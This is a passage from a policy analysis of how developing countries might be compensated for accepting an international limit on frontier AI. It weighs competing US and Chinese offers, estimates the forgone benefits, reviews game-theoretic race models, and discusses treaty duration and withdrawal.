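India has more reason than most countries to ask for the means to build its own AI. Wiaterek and Snoeij describe it as the largest open market for big technology companies and the second-largest market for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They suggest that India could use this position to demand both frontier systems and what it needs to develop its own. It made a similar demand for technology in the ozone talks. A country with a large market can offer suppliers access to customers as well as restraint, so it may get much of what it wants without accepting restrictions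 on AI.

### How rival offers raise the price of a limit

The consultant George Chen described WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica, according to Fortune (2026). Wiaterek and Snoeij compare this kind of AI benefit sharing to foreign aid, which governments have long used to win influence. They worry that developing countries will have to choose sides and will end up more dependent on whichever supplier they pick.

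Competition between providers also lets recipients avoid conditions. Suppose a US-led coalition offers Veldia AI access worth 6 if it agrees not to train frontier models, which means forgoing benefits worth 4. If China offers access worth 3 without that condition, Veldia gains more from China's offer, because the coalition's offer leaves it a net gain of only 2.

| Situation | Gain if Veldia accepts the limit | Gain if it refuses | Smallest coalition offer Veldia would accept |
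|---|---|---|---|
| No Chinese offer | 6 − 4 = 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Veldia can use only one supplier | 6 − 4 = 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Veldia can use both, for different purposes | 6 + 3 − 4 = 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Both suppliers require the limit, and Veldia picks one | 6 − 4 = 2 | 0 | 4 |

The Chinese offer raises the coalition's price from 4 to 7 if Veldia has to choose one offer. It also does so if Veldia can accept both but the two systems do the same job, since the weaker system then adds nothing. If Veldia can accept both and the systems do different jobs, such as an American chatbot and Chinese weather warnings, the Chinese offer does not affect the price.

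Countries do not always have to choose between American and Chinese initiatives. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. But general-purpose AI models from different countries compete directly. CEPA, a research centre in Washington, predicted during the June dispute that Chinese systems would probably match Fable 5 within months. It added that many of them have fewer safeguards and that American export controls cannot reach them. Threatening to withhold an American model gives the United States little leverage once a country can get a similar one elsewhere.

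Uncertainty about American access has a similar effect. If Veldia thinks it has a one-in-three chance of losing access through no fault of its own, the coalition's offer of 6 is worth only 4 to it, which is exactly what it would lose by accepting the limit. Veldia would then refuse if China offered a similar system without conditions. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) discusses the June cut-off alongside other countries' growing ambition to have AI systems under their own control. A government that builds its own system no longer has to trust either supplier, but building one is what a limit on frontier development is meant to prevent.

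In Geneva, Guterres called for "locked-in access" for developing countries. Guaranteed access would be more useful to them, but suppliers could no longer withdraw it from a country that broke an agreement. A narrower guarantee could protect access as long as the recipient kept to agreed terms, and let an independent body decide whether it was complying.

Suppliers could remove the advantage of refusing a limit by all attaching the same one to their offers, as the last row of the table shows. Nuclear exporters moved in this direction after India's 1974 test. For AI, the United States and China would matter most, since together they have about 90% of the computing power in the largest 500 AI supercomputers. As long as they compete for partners, each has a reason to leave out any condition that might send a country to the other.

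## Could the exchange work for frontier AI?

The price of a limit starts from what a country would lose, and competition between suppliers pushes it up. A limit on frontier AI could deprive a developing country of the chance to build frontier systems itself and of the use of better systems that others would have built. Losing its own project matters little for nearly every developing country. The loss of better systems could matter a great deal, but few countries could get paid for it.

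### Losing a project and losing better systems

Few countries could run a frontier AI project. In January 2025, Dennis and colleagues counted mainly the United States and China as frontier states, with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates trying to catch up. They cite estimates that the computing used to train two 2023 models, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, cost $78 million and $191 million respectively. Developers are now planning data centres that would each draw about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

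A country that gives up such a project loses only the project's expected value minus its cost. Suppose a government could spend $5 billion on a 5% chance of a model worth $40 billion to it. That chance is worth $2 billion, less than the project costs, so in purely economic terms the country loses nothing from a ban. The government might still pay extra for independence from foreign suppliers. A country like India, with many engineers and a large market, would also have better odds of success.

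The loss of better systems would follow from the leaders' decision to stop, so it counts towards F in the acceptance condition only for a country whose refusal to sign would lead them to continue. For most other countries, the main cost of signing is compliance. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which drafted the agreement to halt superintelligence, expects monitoring costs to burden small economies most and suggests that richer members share them. This would cover part of a small country's incremental cost, but would not compensate it for the lost benefits of better systems.

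### The loss at 0.1% and 1% of output

A rough calculation shows how large that uncovered loss could be. Low- and middle-income countries produced an average of $6,002 per person in 2024, according to the World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product Per Capita for Low and Middle Income Countries*. The World Bank's *Low & middle income* page gives their population as 6.56 billion, so together they produced about $39.4 trillion. China produced about $18.7 trillion of this, based on quarterly figures from the data company Knoema, which leaves about $20.6 trillion for the rest.

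The poorest countries have a much smaller combined GDP. In 2024, it was $7.94 trillion for lower-middle-income countries, including India (World Bank, *Gross Domestic Product for Lower Middle Income Countries*), and $0.47 trillion for low-income countries (World Bank, *Gross Domestic Product for Low Income Countries*).

| Countries | Output in 2024 | Yearly loss at 0.1% | Yearly loss at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
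| All low- and middle-income countries except China | $20.6 trillion | $21 billion | $206 billion |
| Low- and lower-middle-income countries only | $8.4 trillion | $8 billion | $84 billion |

The two rates are assumptions, not forecasts. For the larger group, they come to about $4 and $40 per person a year. Dennis and colleagues report that some economists expect AI to have only a modest effect on productivity, while others want governments to plan for very rapid automation. Output also excludes some benefits, such as the value of the extra years a patient lives after a better diagnosis.

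The loss would be larger if it built up over time. If it stayed at 0.1% of output, the larger group would lose $103 billion over five years. But if better AI would have raised growth by 0.1 percentage points a year, output would be 0.1% lower in the first year and 0.2% lower in the second, rising to 0.5% by the fifth. The five-year loss would then be about $310 billion.

Existing proposals are far smaller than these sums. The UN's AI fund would start with at most $3 billion, or about 15% of one year's loss at the lower rate and 1.5% at the higher rate. The ozone fund's average of $125 million a year would cover less than 1% even at the lower rate. Official climate finance for 2024 was $136.7 billion, more than six times the lower loss and about two-thirds of the higher one. Even Oxfam's estimate of its true value, $33–45 billion, exceeds the lower loss. Compensation at 0.1% would be expensive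 but within the range of what rich countries already provide in climate finance. At 1%, it would have no precedent among the cases where countries were paid for restraint.

Developing countries would also gain from lower risk. Suppose a catastrophe would cost a country 20 years' output. A limit that costs 1% of output a year is worth accepting if it lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by at least 1 in 2,000. If the limit costs 0.1%, a reduction of 1 in 20,000 is enough.

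Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, count the delay to AI's benefits as a drawback of a halt, but they consider human extinction unacceptably likely on the current course. A government that agrees with them would want the halt even without payment, while one that thinks the danger is remote would see mostly the loss and might suspect the leading countries of using safety to protect their position. The case for compensation therefore depends at least as much on how governments judge the risk as on what AI is worth to them.

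### Whose acceptance matters

If a coalition paid every developing country the same amount per person, most of the money would go to governments whose refusal to join would change little. The MIRI team considers it vital to include the countries that hold very large numbers of advanced chips and those that control crucial steps in making them, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands. South Korean companies and one American firm dominate the market for the memory these chips need.

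These suppliers are mostly rich and would lose sales if members capped chip production. Their claim would resemble that of India's chemical companies, which were paid to close working plants. A development fund would be the wrong way to compensate the suppliers.

Countries with cheap electricity could quickly become important. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites data showing that developers built one frontier data centre in about four months and plan to build a gigawatt-scale one in 12 months. But electricity alone gives a country little leverage, because chips are scarcer and can go elsewhere. A host's bargaining power comes from the chips already on its soil. If the coalition refuses to replace those chips, that power shrinks as they wear out or become obsolete, so a host has good reason to bargain early.

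Other countries could shelter a banned project. The MIRI team worries that companies would move research to places without inspectors, and that a few relocated specialists could make a small programme much more capable. Better training methods would also let such a programme use fewer chips.

Paying governments not to shelter banned research would be risky, because almost any government could easily threaten to do it. The ozone fund could refuse to pay for factories built after a cut-off date, but a promise not to host researchers involves no factory whose construction date could be checked. The MIRI team proposes rules that would apply to members' citizens and companies abroad, and funded jobs in safer research for former AI developers. The jobs are also a side payment, but they go directly to the people who might otherwise move.

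Most of the remaining countries matter mainly for legitimacy. The draft agreement would allow members to seize chips or sabotage data centres, and those actions would be much harder to defend if most governments had rejected the agreement. A single small country's vote changes little, so these countries would do better to bargain together, as developing countries did over the ozone fund. They might accept a real say in who may train large models, and in when the limit ends, as part of their compensation. The leading powers would spend little money on this but would give up some control, which they may value more.

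China's position has changed most since the ozone negotiations. It joined that treaty as a country that would be paid, but an AI agreement would limit its own frontier work. By agreeing, China would give up its own projects and also the better systems that the United States would probably go on to train if China refused. If that loss were 1% of China's output, it would be about $187 billion a year, and it is hard to imagine the US Congress approving a payment of that size to a rival.

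But China's signature could also lead the US to restrain itself, so its B is far larger than a small country's. Each power's main reason to sign would therefore have to be the limits the other accepts. The US could also offer China easier access to American chips, at little cost to the US budget. China still negotiates alongside the G77, so a fund would need a rule about who qualifies. The fund could pay only countries below a set income that have no developer training models near the limit, much as the ozone treaty reserved its help for developing countries that used few CFCs per person.

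### What each form of payment would be worth

A share of AI profits would pay poorer countries less under a limit on AI, when they would have more to be compensated for. Suppose AI companies would earn $1 trillion a year without a limit and $400 billion with one. A 1% share would bring poorer countries $10 billion a year without the limit but only $4 billion with it. The Windfall Clause has a worse problem, because it applies only to profits above a very high threshold, which companies might never reach under a limit.

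Profits could also rise for a while, since companies would save the cost of training new models and face fewer new competitors. A fixed yearly sum would protect recipients from this uncertainty about profits. Governments could fund it with a charge on the use of existing systems.

Computing power would remain useful, but a country can also use it for the restricted activity. Dennis and colleagues count its flexibility as an advantage because the same chips can train a new model, adapt an old one or run an application. That flexibility is also a danger under the draft agreement, since 1,000 donated chips could reach the limit above which training is banned in about 12 days.

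Donors could keep the chips in inspected buildings or offer access to them through the cloud. Some cloud services give users direct control of the hardware, which skilled developers need for original work. Others provide ready-made tools for building applications. These tools are easier to restrict, but a country learns less about developing AI by using them.

A general limit would at least make computing power easier to share, because companies would no longer need their largest clusters for training and could spare some of them for other countries. But growing demand for running existing models might use up much of that capacity.

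Access to finished systems would also keep its value longer than it does now. A model given to a hospital today may look outdated in a year, but if nobody could train a much better one, it would remain among the best available. The provider could still cut off access, as foreign customers of Anthropic learned in June 2026. Giving the hospital its own copy of the model would prevent this, but the provider would then have nothing to withdraw if the country broke the agreement.

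### Existing and open-weight models as a substitute

A limit would leave countries with the AI that already exists, and many have barely begun to use it. The UN's scientific panel found that systems built for particular tasks are already useful in health and farming. Dennis and colleagues report that only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. One study they cite found that 47% of the region's urban residents had internet access, compared with 12% in rural areas. For people who are offline, an internet connection and a good existing model would probably help more in the next few years than a better model would.

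Slow adoption also postpones the loss. If a country usually adopts new systems three years after their release, a five-year limit starting in 2027 would not affect it until 2030. At a discount rate of 10%, this delay reduces the present value of the loss by a quarter. That is little consolation to a country that was hoping to adopt AI faster. Existing models would also become a poorer substitute the longer the limit lasted.

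Countries can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of China's in 2026. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek publish many of their strongest models, so a country without access to an American system can often download one that is less than a year behind. The gap may be wider in practice, because developers can keep their newest models private, and a country still needs chips and engineers to run a downloaded model.

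Free models that can be downloaded greatly reduce the value of offered access. Suppose an American system would bring a country $100 million a year, while a free model would bring $85 million after the cost of running it. The offer is then worth $15 million a year, and the country would reject any limit that cost it more. A supplier might do better by offering what a download lacks, such as reliable hosting, training for users or support in local languages.

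Under a general limit, a country could keep every open-weight model it had already downloaded, which would protect it if a provider later broke its promises. But the limit would stop Chinese developers from training better models and giving them away. Countries that expected to get those models for free would lose them, and a fair estimate of the total loss would have to include this. An agreement that left China out would avoid this loss, but Chinese models would keep improving, so the offer of American access would remain weak.

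### When sharing technology makes a race worse

Some forms of payment could make the competition more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states racing to use a powerful technology that could cause a disaster for both. Each state gains knowledge over time and decides in each round whether to use the technology or wait. Using a more capable version improves a state's chance of winning but makes disaster more likely. Once a state reaches the highest level of knowledge, it can use the technology safely.

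The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 if there is a disaster. Here e measures enmity, or how much each state would mind the other winning. It lies between 0 and 1, so both would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

A simplified case shows how the incentives work. Two rivals have equal knowledge, and e is 0.5. If both wait until one can use the technology safely, each has an even chance of losing and expects −0.25. One of them could instead rush out a version with a 20% chance of ending the race, through either victory or disaster. If the chance of disaster is d, rushing is worth

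−d − (0.8 × 0.25) = −d − 0.2

because there is an 80% chance that nothing happens and the rivals are back where they started. Rushing beats waiting if d is below 5%. At 6%, both states wait and no disaster occurs. If safety research then lowers d to 4%, rushing becomes worthwhile, and a disaster that could not have happened before becomes possible. Stafford and colleagues find that partial safety improvements can backfire in this way, though large enough improvements reduce the danger.

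Helping a weaker state catch up can also raise or lower the danger. If enmity is moderate, or the weaker state has little chance of winning with the technology it has, it holds back until it catches up. Sharing technology with it can therefore bring it into the competition. But if enmity is high and the weaker state's technology is fairly good, it gambles on an unsafe version because it expects to lose otherwise. Catching up then makes it more careful, since it can get the same performance at less risk.

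The gap between the United States and China is short, so their rivalry may be closer to the case in which catching up makes a state more careful. But Stafford and colleagues warn against treating this as a general reason to help the state that is behind. They suggest that reducing enmity, or giving both sides reasons not to use the riskiest technology, may work better.

Most developing countries have little reason to race the United States. Stafford and colleagues give the example of Britain, which would be unlikely to compromise on safety to match a new American weapon. The greater danger is that helping one country would alarm its regional rival, or that the technology would leak to a more serious competitor. These risks are much lower when sharing medical applications than when sharing training methods.

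In *The IAEA Solution*, also a preliminary paper, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask when sharing could keep a weaker state out of the race. In their model, the leader passes on one older discovery each time it makes a new one. The weaker state does no research, and the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

The arrangement can last because the weaker state never falls further behind, so its threat to resume research stays credible. With cash payments, the gap grows until the leader no longer needs to pay. The weaker state can foresee this and may refuse the money at the start. Stafford and Trager find other cases in which only cash works, so neither form of compensation is always better.

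The size of the leader's lead over the weaker state can decide whether they reach a deal. In one example, both sides cooperate when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the lead is only one discovery, the weaker state would rather race, and if it is three or more, the leader would rather keep its discoveries to itself.

Most developing countries are much further behind than that and have no credible threat to preserve. In some versions of the model, a state that is far enough behind stays out of the race and receives nothing. The model also assumes that the leader keeps pursuing a transformative breakthrough, so it fits a non-proliferation agreement better than a general limit. Under a general limit, the leader would have no stream of new discoveries and would eventually run out of old ones to share.

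### Redundancy, coercion and dependence

Offering AI to developing countries secures nothing in return if companies would sell it to them anyway. Dennis and colleagues note that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were available in most countries by January 2025. But companies have less reason to bring power and internet connections to poor rural areas, or to build good systems for languages with few paying customers. A coalition could concentrate on these gaps.

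A power line or a cable is hard to withdraw once it is built, so payers could build in stages and fund each new stage only if the country had kept to the limit. The payments to India for closing its CFC plants followed the same principle, with much of the money arriving while production was still falling.

Dennis and colleagues also warn that powerful countries could use shared benefits to coerce weaker ones. The MIRI team's plan includes bans on importing AI services from non-members and restrictions on the raw materials non-members need, so a poor country might sign only to avoid these penalties. Supporters can reply that the ozone treaty also used trade restrictions, and that one reckless AI project could harm everyone. This is a good argument for penalties, but it does not explain why poorer countries should bear the loss. The ozone treaty's members also offered money, and gave recipients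 half the seats on the committee that spent it.

A country can become dependent on benefits even when they arrive on schedule. If it builds its schools and clinics around a foreign system and the provider withdraws that system, the country may be worse off than if it had refused the offer. Conditions attached to the benefits can also prevent a country from learning. Dennis and colleagues point to technology transfers under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, where restrictive intellectual property terms made it hard for recipients to adapt the technology.

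Recipients would be safer with things they could keep, such as trained staff, downloaded models and the right to change suppliers, but each of these would weaken the payers' leverage. A treaty could let a country that broke the limit keep the systems its hospitals already used but deny it upgrades and additional computing power. This penalty would be milder than a complete cut-off, and payers would probably find it easier to carry out.

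Payers might still stop paying. Stafford and Trager answer that the recipient can go back to research, but this protects only a country with a serious research programme. Other countries would need the money deposited in advance, perhaps with an independent trustee who released it each year after inspectors confirmed compliance. Full compensation for a five-year limit that cost 0.1% of output would require a deposit of about $103 billion. Ecuador's backers did not deposit even the $100 million it wanted by the end of 2011, so a fund of this size would need much stronger political support.

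### How long the limit lasts and who can leave

Nobody can calculate the total benefits a country would forgo under a limit without knowing when the limit will end. Finke reviewed eight international agreements or groups of agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the ozone treaties, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. For AI, Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, such as adequate protection against AI systems escaping human control. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

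A fixed term would also limit the cost of compensation. Compensating developing countries other than China at a constant 0.1% of their output would cost $103 billion over five years and about $145 billion over seven. At 1%, the totals would be about $1 trillion and $1.4 trillion.

Finke acknowledges that broad restrictions would forgo some of AI's benefits but proposes no payments. The paper's main inducement to join is the freedom to leave, since governments are more likely to sign an agreement they can get out of. A member could withdraw because of extraordinary events after giving four months' notice. Finke based this period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre, so that members could respond if an outsider started to catch up. The period is fairly short, as about 72% of the notice periods in a sample of 86 agreements were at least as long. If every country able to develop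 frontier AI had signed, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause.

The right to leave the agreement is worth much more to a country that has chips. The United States could restart its training runs soon after withdrawing, but a country without chips that had lost its promised payments would gain little from leaving. If countries can leave at short notice, their restraint is also less valuable to payers, who would want to pay in small instalments.

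The MIRI team's agreement is much stricter. A departing country would have 12 months to help disable its large chip clusters and other assets it could use to build superintelligence. It could still face sanctions or sabotage afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. Restraint would last longer under these terms, but like Ukraine when it gave up its last nuclear warheads, a country would lose its best means of responding to a broken promise.

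Payments could also affect how members vote on ending the limit. Finke warns that some groups may work to keep an agreement in force even after AI can be developed safely. Countries that receive money each year until the limit ends could be among them, especially if they use little advanced AI. Payers could remove this incentive by promising a fixed total for the five years, payable in full even if members lift the limit early.
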